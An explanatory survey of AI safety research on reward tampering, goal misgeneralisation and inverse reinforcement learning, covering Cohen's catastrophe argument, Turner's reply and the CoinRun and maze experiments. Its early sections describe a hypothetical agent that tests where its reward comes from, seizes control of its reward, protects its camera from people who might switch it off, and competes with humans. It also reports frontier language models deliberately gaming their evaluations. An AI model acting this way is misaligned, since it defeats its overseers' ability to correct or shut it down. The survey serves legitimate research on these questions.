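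In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a state *s* has a true utility u*(s), but the agent observes d_s(u*(s)), where the function d_s represents how the state changes the signal, if at all. If d_s has left the signal unchanged in every visited state, the log contains no data on states where d_s changes it.

The states that distinguish the two models may be easy to reach. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes an experiment in which the agent arranges for a piece of paper to cover the box, then checks whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number on the paper. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number that the camera sees.

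The interviewers suggest that the designers could hold up the paper during training and tell the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen replies that this correction must also reach the agent as a signal, perhaps from a button. The proximal model can then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data just as well. Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was what satisfied the designers.

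This exchange also suggests a possible defence. Each exception makes the proximal model longer, while the distal model stays the same length. With enough exceptions, a simplicity prior might make the proximal model so improbable that the agent would never test it. Cohen says it would be interesting to see whether such approaches could work.

### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be catastrophic. The conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, states and defends one by one. In paraphrase, they are:

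1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It does not have a large inductive bias in favour of the distal model over the proximal one.
4. It can find a cheap experiment to tell the two models apart.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
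6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent tests the models and comes to pursue the signal. The last two concern what happens next. The agent can always make its future rewards slightly more secure, for example by protecting the camera against asteroids or against people who might switch it off. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would therefore compete with humans for all available energy and would win.

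Assumption 3, which concerns the prior, requires the agent to keep considering the proximal model, but not to favour it. How much bias would violate the assumption depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the interview, Cohen says that an agent should not bother with a test if one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the other (a difference of about 30 bits) and only the next five rewards matter. With millions of rewards still to come, an agent might run a test that takes little effort despite a difference of 15 or 20 bits, just as the robot found the third door worth opening once it had a second episode.

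Cohen accepts that the assumption fails for an agent that has only ever played chess. For that agent, "reward comes from winning" is a very short hypothesis. The proximal alternative is longer because it has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won.

An agent that works in the real world needs to model computers and cameras anyway, so pointing to one of them as the source of reward takes few extra bits. Cohen also expects developers to build agents on top of pre-trained models of the world, which would already contain these concepts. Engineers might instead confine agents to small artificial problems, as they did with AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. But somebody has to work out which small problems are useful, and Cohen expects a very advanced agent to be better at this than people, so engineers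 would have little incentive to keep it confined.

The essay also argues that an agent which dismisses the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable hypotheses too, making it worse at its job. This is plausible if the bias arises by accident, but less convincing if designers build it in on purpose, since they could target only that kind of hypothesis.

Description length can't settle whether Assumption 3 will hold for a particular system, because the difference in length between the two models depends on the language used to describe them. For a trained network, that language is its architecture and everything it learned earlier. Cohen's personal estimates, deliberately skewed towards optimism, are a 25 percent chance that the assumption fails for at least 35 percent of the extremely advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid the problem, and a 3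 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent of them. Combined with similar estimates for laws, enforcement and the other assumptions, these imply at least a 39 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

Some designs avoid the conclusion by violating a different assumption. An agent that optimizes only its next few rewards has less to gain from an experiment, which undermines Assumption 4. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that evaluates each plan by the worst of several plausible models, which violates Assumption 2.

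### Would a trained agent pursue reward at all?

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that in many training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it and is not something the agent seeks. Turner therefore rejects the idea of an agent that wonders where its reward comes from.

Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because its decisions come from tendencies that concern rubbish, and pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons instead of throwing rubbish away.

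Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not determine what those agents aim for. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their aim.

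Turner also disputes the relevance of theorems that reinforcement learning converges to the reward-maximising policy. These theorems apply to agents that explore thoroughly enough to find every source of reward. A real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so it might never experience the reward for seizing the button.

According to a 2023 note, the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without building a model that predicts the environment, so its scope is narrower than its title suggests. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real systems will resemble AIXI. Cohen's argument concerns agents that predict where their rewards will come from, so Cohen and Turner could both be right about different agents. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous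 writer gwern disagrees with Turner even about existing methods, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Cohen's main reply is about tasks in which the agent has to discover its goal as it goes. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each 50 times, an agent must use its first few attempts at each game to work out what raises the score, and then do more of it. Cohen concludes that an agent that performs well across many such tasks has to try to get reward. He regards the claim that a chess program "just wants to win" as another way of saying that the program has an enormous inductive bias towards the distal model. On that reading, Turner's objection is a claim that Assumption 3 is false.

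The video game example shows that a capable agent must use its score as evidence about what to do. It doesn't show what the agent would do if the score no longer reflected what happened in the game, because in the example it always does. An agent that treats its goal as an open question would want to run the experiment with the paper, while one whose training has already given it a fixed concern for rubbish would have no use for the result. The disagreement is largely about which kind of agent training will produce.

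Cohen expects better training methods to favour the first kind, and considers evolution a poor guide because it is slow and can select only on what has happened to real organisms. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed for long enough to affect human instincts. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such novelties in advance and correct the agent's behaviour in states the agent has never visited, provided that its model of those states and the rewards in them is right.

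Another objection is that agents do pursue reward, but good design can remove their incentive to tamper with it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish between tampering with the program that computes the reward and tampering with the program's input, for example by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. They use diagrams of what can influence what to find designs in which neither kind of tampering helps the agent get what it is maximising. They say that these designs work however capable the agent becomes.

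Cohen does not accept this solution, although Hutter is an author of both papers. Cohen argues that the method for preventing input tampering requires the agent to know its environment in advance, and nobody can write down a perfect model of the real world. An agent that has to learn its model will again have to consider several hypotheses about where its goal information comes from.

Current language models provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and deliberately take unwanted actions to score well. These models could be pursuing reward, or they could be trying to pass whatever test they are given. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists further possibilities, including a model that aims to be selected for deployment by developers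 and would give up reward if that improved its chances.

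## What do trained agents do when training leaves the goal open?

Researchers can design a small video game in which pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward during training, then test the agent where the goals require different behaviour. What it does in the test shows which goal, if either, it learned.

### The coin that moved

Koch, Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and published an expanded version in 2022. Their best-known test used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the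 end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. This can happen even when the reward function is well written. In CoinRun, the reward was for the coin, as the designers intended.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and counted. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. This looks like partial success, but a crude policy that picked at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall until time ran out, with the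 coin behind it. (The original study used a different baseline, so its scores are not directly comparable.)

A little variety in the coin's position during training changed the result. Koch and colleagues trained additional agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels, and the agents ran past the coin less often as the share rose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) interprets these results as showing that 2 percent was enough to prevent the failure. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level, at varying positions, went on to collect coins anywhere.

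A person can also supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues presented their own proprietary algorithm, which produced two candidate reward functions from levels with moved coins, without seeing any rewards there. A person then chose between the candidates by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.

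### How rare can the telling levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when a small number of informative levels is not enough. They compared a true goal with a proxy goal, which is a reward function that usually leads to the same behaviour. In their example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

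A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if the proxy is reaching the corner of a maze and the true goal is reaching the cheese, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest route to both is the same. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse could go to the corner and stay there until time ran out, without reaching the cheese. The definitions treat the two goals differently because what matters is whether training in a level ever penalises pursuit of the proxy.

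Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

Theorem 1 says that if α ≤ ε, this allows a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In non-distinguishing levels, such a policy loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it can lose at most 1. Its average shortfall in training is therefore at most

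(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε.

After deployment, the shortfall can be more than β × C. Suppose one training maze in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner, and the tolerance ε is 0.01. A policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average in training, well within the tolerance. If every maze after deployment has its cheese away from the corner and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.5 on average.

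The theorem does not imply that training will find this policy, since a policy that goes to the cheese also passes the test. Which one training finds depends on the inductive bias. If α is zero, the proxy policy is exactly optimal in training, so better optimisation can't rule it out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes the general result that if training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one outside training.

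Theorem 2 uses a different training objective, minimax expected regret. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's current policy has the most regret, and the agent is trained to minimise this worst-case regret. If the agent can see the whole maze, a single policy can take the shortest route to the cheese in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels it meets after deployment.

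The mouse that always runs to the corner fails this test. Its average regret in training was at most 0.001, but its regret is more than 0.5 if the adversary chooses only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The adversary can do this however rare those mazes were in the original training set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every mixture of levels is within ε of the minimum worst-case regret.

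The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. If two mazes look the same to the mouse but have cheese at opposite ends, no policy has zero regret in both. The agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret in other mazes below the worst-case regret it can't avoid in these two.

Theorem 2 is consistent with the proof that observed rewards can't determine the rewards of unvisited states, because the adversary makes the agent visit the informative states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward signal in those states correctly favours the true goal. But a designer who never thought about cheese outside the corner may have written a reward function that is wrong in those mazes.

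### Mice, cheese and keys

To test the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds, each 13 by 13 squares with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also used 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The standard training method, domain randomisation, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises average return.

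| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese placed at random | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key each time. An agent that values keys for their own sake does almost as well as one that values only chests when keys are scarce, but wastes time collecting keys it can't use when they are plentiful. Koch and colleagues had already seen an agent in an earlier version of the game go out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

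Agents given standard training with fewer distinguishing levels than the table shows still did well in the usual levels. In the distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy goal, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish environment.

The researchers compared this with two methods that approximate the adversary. One, a form of prioritised level replay, stores the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on those. The other, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small random edits to stored ones. Calculating regret in either method requires an estimate of the best possible return in a level. In practice, this is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also used an algorithm that solves each maze exactly.

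In most cases the adversary found the rare distinguishing levels and replayed them far more often than they occurred in the original distribution, as the theory predicts. In the corner environment, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

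But the regret-based methods also failed in some settings. Replay can only repeat a level that has already turned up, so it did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so they did not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers let the edits move the cheese too, ACCEL was able to learn the right goal from a distribution with no distinguishing levels.

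The other failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than standard training. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely got a high return, so its best return so far was well below what was possible. This made the estimated regret too low, and the adversary passed over the levels the agent most needed. ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels seems to have made this worse.

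Choosing the levels where the agent's return is lowest does not remove the need to estimate regret. If some mazes have walled-off cheese, every policy gets zero return there, so an adversary that selects only for low returns could choose those mazes forever. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this objective can also lead to goal misgeneralisation.

### What selects the goal in a neural network?

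Koch and colleagues suggest that a network is more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy is simpler than the true goal, easier to recognise, or rewarded more often along the way. In CoinRun, "keep moving right" is a very simple rule for choosing actions. To test a case without such a rule, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem at random places in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always went to the star, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

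Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger experiment and found the opposite tendency. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes 100 times on every possible pair of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest.

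Both teams used convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and the same learning algorithm. Nobody could have used the rule that networks learn the simplest goal to predict whether the agents would choose by colour or by shape. Still, the agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

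Better evidence of a bias towards simplicity comes from untrained networks. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, which set a network's weights at random and checked which Boolean function it computed, that is, which rule it used to turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Functions with short descriptions came up more often, largely regardless of how the researchers drew the weights. These frequencies form a prior over functions, the closest experimental counterpart to the simplicity prior in the theory. Training may strengthen the bias. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that keeping a network's weights small, a standard practice, acts as a very strong prior for functions that short programs can compute.

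Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, deliberately changed the bias. Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its input. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Earlier work had found that ReLU is a major source of the simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to design new activation functions for particular tasks. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

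For classifying images, the algorithm found activation functions very close to those engineers already use. For predicting numbers and for data in tables, it found functions that improved accuracy by letting the networks learn more complex rules. When several image features predicted the right answer equally well, different activation functions led networks to rely on different features. Similarly, changing the description language of a simplicity prior can reverse a learner's decision about an unvisited room even when the data stay the same.

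The same flexibility makes the word "simple" less informative than it sounds. *Solomonoff induction* points out that every computable predictor is biased towards simplicity under some measure of description length. To use simplicity to explain why an agent ran past the coin, we would need to measure the complexity of both goals for that network without looking at what the agent did. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of small Boolean functions, which is very different from measuring the complexity of "reach the coin".

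### Language models

The evidence for language models is less direct because it is harder to say which goals their training left open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation as one way general-purpose AI can become misaligned, but its example is the agent that ignored the moved coin.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test that resembles keys and chests. A language-model agent had to reach a goal square in a grid. In one version it needed a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded every time. In another, one of two equally short routes passed a key that opened nothing. Useless objects like this systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The researchers conjecture that training taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the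 prompt did not always suppress this association. Unlike the CoinRun designers, they did not control the training that may have produced the bias, so their explanation remains a guess.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let people and five language models choose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model differed little. The task left the goal open, so no choice of goal was wrong, but a model's bias can evidently lead it to choose in much the same way every time.

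### Does a trained network behave like a Bayesian learner?

A policy network maps what the agent sees to actions, and training adjusts this mapping to increase reward. The network doesn't list reward functions and assign probabilities to them, but one part of the Bayesian argument still applies exactly. Suppose one team rewards the CoinRun agent for touching the coin and another rewards it for reaching the right-hand end, in levels where these always happen at the same moment. If both teams start with the same network and the same random numbers, every reward and every adjustment will be the same, so they will end up with identical agents. In levels where the coin is somewhere else, that agent can't be optimal for both teams.

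The analogy no longer holds when training includes a few distinguishing levels. If rewards are deterministic, a single visit to an empty corner lets a Bayesian learner rule out "reward for the corner". In the corner environment, standard training with 1 percent distinguishing levels provided such evidence repeatedly but still produced agents that misgeneralised. The rewards in the data were therefore enough to tell the two goals apart, but occasional losses affected the average too little for training to correct the policy.

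Different parts of a trained network may fit different reward functions. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues report that the critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the wall passable, the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times that it reached the wall. If it had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor's behaviour fitted "move right" and the critic's estimates fitted "get to the wall", although the true reward was for the coin.

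The order of the evidence can also affect what a network learns, even when it would not affect a Bayesian's conclusions. Brown and Young found that agents trained on two goals in succession kept some attraction to the first. If the goals shared a feature, such as being a cross, that feature became more attractive, and the new feature gained less attraction than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order could significantly change the final preferences.

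They explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 10, all values start at 0, and features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives 5 to red and 5 to cross. If a black cross comes next, it already has a value of 5 from its shape, so training splits the remaining 5 between black and cross. A Bayesian learner that starts with the same bell-shaped prior for each feature, and learns that both objects are worth 10, reaches the same estimates whichever object comes first.

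| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of training: red cross, then black cross | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Model of training: black cross, then red cross | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Bayesian learner, either order | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

After one goal, the model of training and the Bayesian learner assign the same values, since both divide the 10 equally between red and cross. They differ after the second goal because the Bayesian learner keeps the constraint that red and cross add up to 10, and therefore adjusts red when it learns more about crosses. The model of training changes only the values of the current goal's features.

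The full version of Brown and Young's model allows agents to learn some features faster than others and allows training on one feature to affect another. It predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals even when fitted only to agents trained on one. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain a fairly small part of the differences between agents. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same type of network in the same kind of maze.

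## How much does an expert's behaviour reveal when the rewards are hidden?

The CoinRun agents received a reward during training each time they reached the coin. Someone who only watches an expert has less information, because they see the expert's states and actions but not the rewards.

To find out how much such a record could reveal at best, theorists assume that the observer has unlimited data and a correct model of the expert's behaviour. Cao and colleagues explain that if the expert keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which it takes a given action converges to the probability of that action. The same kind of counting gives the transition probabilities. The observer then knows the policy and the environment exactly but still has to work out which reward functions could have led to that policy, and the answer depends on how the expert chooses actions.

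### An expert who always acts optimally

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell considered an expert who always takes a best action, where each state s has a reward R(s). P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert follows its policy, and Pₐ is the matrix when it takes some other action *a* instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, uses the values of the states to derive the condition R must meet for the expert's policy to be optimal.

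The value of each state under the expert's policy is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's choice is optimal if no alternative leads to better states on average, which means that P₁V ≥ PₐV. (The reward of the present state drops out, since the expert gets it whatever it does next.) Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

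(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action *a*.

A reward function makes the expert's policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action.

If R is 0 everywhere, the left side is 0, so the condition holds for any policy and environment. Any constant reward also satisfies the condition, because every policy is then equally good. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions. In the three-room building, an expert who always goes right shows only that the right-hand room is at least as good as each of the others. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for the left, right and third rooms satisfy the condition, and so do −50, −3 and −4.

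Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. According to Cao and colleagues, they picked the reward function that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This avoids the zero reward, but the preference for sharp separation is the observer's, and nothing in the data supports it.

Another way to exclude the zero reward is to assume that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. Any action it never takes must then be strictly worse, so the zero reward fits only an expert that takes every action in every state. Many solutions still remain. If rewards can depend on actions, for example, the observer can give a reward of 1 to every action the expert takes in each state and 0 to all others. This reward fits any expert's behaviour, because it assumes that the expert values the actions themselves.

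### Moving reward along a path

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, leaves optimal behaviour and the total discounted rewards of episodes unchanged. On a two-step path with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a potential of 5 on the middle state adds 4.5 to the first reward and subtracts 5 from the second, so the discounted total changes by 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

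The starting state's potential had to be 0 for totals to stay the same, but it can take any value without changing behaviour. If it is 2, every path from the start loses 2. That loss would show up in a record of totals, but it gives an agent no reason to choose a different path, since all the paths lose the same amount. In general, shaping lowers the value of every action in state *s* by Φ(s), so the differences between the actions' values stay the same.

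Constant repetition does not remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues give the example of a system that moves through groups of states in a fixed cycle. Suppose a worker alternates between day and night shifts, again with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 9 to the reward for every day shift and subtracting 10 for every night shift does not change the worker's decisions, because this is shaping with a potential of 10 for night and 0 for day. However many shifts the observer watches, they cannot tell from the worker's choices within each shift whether days are better than nights.

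In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe the theorem as partly a rediscovery and cite related work by Porteus from 1975.

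An observer who watches an expert in one known environment knows more about that environment, so the converse doesn't apply. The reward can then be changed in further ways without changing the expert's behaviour.

### Moving reward between outcomes

Suppose a door leads at random to one of two rooms, each with probability ½, and the rooms give rewards of 2 and 0. Rewards of 10 and −8 would have the same average, 1. Since the expert has to choose before it knows which room it will get, it makes the same choice in both cases. (A cautious expert might not, but the usual models assume that only the average matters.)

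Successor redistribution is any change that moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. It also allows any change to the reward of an impossible transition, because that transition has a weight of 0 in the average.

A learner that received the rewards would notice the difference on its first trip through the door, when it got 2 instead of 10, or 0 instead of −8. An observer that saw only the expert's behaviour would never notice it, however many trips it watched. This ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the state and action, because reward then can't be shifted between outcomes.

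### What a complete policy determines

Suppose the observer knows an optimal policy in every state, and the policy takes every optimal action with some probability. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which reward functions fit. To construct one, give each state any number Ψ(s), with 0 for terminal states, and then choose rewards such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

where E is the average over next states. The two sides must be equal for the actions the expert takes, and the left side must be smaller for all others. Ψ is then the value function of the new reward.

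These reward functions include all those that shaping and successor redistribution can produce. They also differ in how much worse each rejected action is. If the expert in the hall always goes right, the other rooms could be slightly worse or far worse.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with probabilities

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

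where the sum is over all actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* and acting optimally from then on. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the expert picks better actions. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Taking logarithms, for any two actions *a* and *b*,

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

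An observer who knows β can therefore work out the difference in value between two actions from how often the expert takes each. Suppose β is 1 and the left, right and third rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The expert then goes right with probability e/(e + 1 + 1) = 0.576 and chooses each of the other rooms with probability 0.212. The logarithm of 0.576/0.212 is 1, which is the difference in reward between the right room and either of the others.

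Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. The sizes of the gaps are now fixed. In the three-room building, only one number remains undetermined, since rewards of 100, 101 and 100 would lead to the same choices as 0, 1 and 0. Adding 100 to every reward is potential shaping with a potential of −100 for the hall.

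An expert with known flaws reveals more about the rewards than a flawless one. This advantage depends on knowing β as well as the form of the model. Doubling all the rewards and halving β gives the same behaviour, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the temperature to 1 (β = 1) and measures rewards in the resulting units.

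The theorem also covers the entropy-regularised model, in which the expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. This expert accounts for its own future randomness when it evaluates an action, whereas a Boltzmann-rational expert evaluates actions as if it will act optimally later. If there is only one choice to make, as in the hall, the two models give the same probabilities.

### A formula for every reward function that fits

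For an entropy-regularised expert, Cao and colleagues give a formula that generates all the reward functions that fit. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and set

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, equal to 1/β. The sum is the average of *v* over the possible next states.

To see why this works, suppose *v* is the value function, which for this expert includes the bonus. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which gives

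Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s).

The term v(s) is the same for every action in the state, so it does not affect the choice, and the remaining term gives the policy π. Cao and colleagues prove that *v* is the value function of this reward and that, for each choice of *v*, no other reward function gives both this policy and these values.

The number of free values is therefore the number of states. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions in each, a reward function has 400 numbers. The policy provides 3 independent probabilities per state, or 300 in all, because the fourth follows from the others. The remaining 100 numbers are the values of *v*.

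According to Cao and colleagues, the ambiguity arises because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Suppose school-leavers either go to university or take a job at once, then live with the result and make no further choices. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. If 73.1 percent go to university, the logarithm of the odds is 1, so university must be worth 1 more overall than a job. The following reward functions all lead to these choices.

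| | Studying, compared with starting work | Later life as a graduate, compared with the alternative | Overall advantage of university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys studying | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Studies for the career | −8 | 10 | −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| Studies despite the career | 5.5 | −5 | 5.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 1 |

A survey of a million school-leavers' decisions would not provide evidence for any of these rewards over the others. People with different rewards would make different choices if universities stopped awarding degrees that led to graduate careers, but the survey would contain no such case.

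Going to university is better by 1 overall under all three reward functions. In general, shaping and successor redistribution don't change the difference in value between two policies from the same starting state, because shaping adds the same amount to both values and successor redistribution adds nothing. A soft-optimal expert, meaning one who follows the entropy-regularised model, therefore reveals how much better one policy is than another in the same environment, even though the reward function remains unknown.

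Van der Laan and colleagues use this to evaluate policies without recovering the true reward. They take the simplest reward function that fits, which comes from setting *v* to 0 in the formula. With λ = 1, this is

f(s, a) = log π(a | s).

On this account, every state is equally good, and the expert prefers an action only for its own sake. This may be a poor description of a student working towards a career, but it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Rawat and Rust call the same function a trivial estimator of the reward, because it fits observed behaviour perfectly whatever the true reward is.

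Economists understood much of this before machine-learning researchers did. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and later work by Ng and colleagues and by Magnac and Thesmar with showing that choice probabilities do not determine a unique reward. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper with the result that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice. Since that model and the entropy-regularised one give the same choice probabilities, the result of Cao and colleagues corresponds to this one, stated in different terms. The economists' rewards depend only on states and actions, so successor redistribution does not arise.

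### What the expert reveals by avoiding a room

These results assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. An observer who has only trajectories learns the policy only in the states the expert visits. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with some probability, so with unlimited data its trajectories cover every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only ambiguity this adds, compared with knowing the full policy, is that unreachable transitions can have any reward.

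With limited data, some reachable states will still be missing from the record, and their absence is evidence about the rewards. Suppose an expert knows the whole building and makes one trip, to the right-hand room. The table gives the probability of this choice for three possible rewards in the third room, when the reward is 0 in the left room and 1 in the right.

| Third room's reward | Boltzmann-rational expert, β = 1 | The same expert, third door locked | Expert who always acts optimally |
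|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00012 | 0.731 | 0 |

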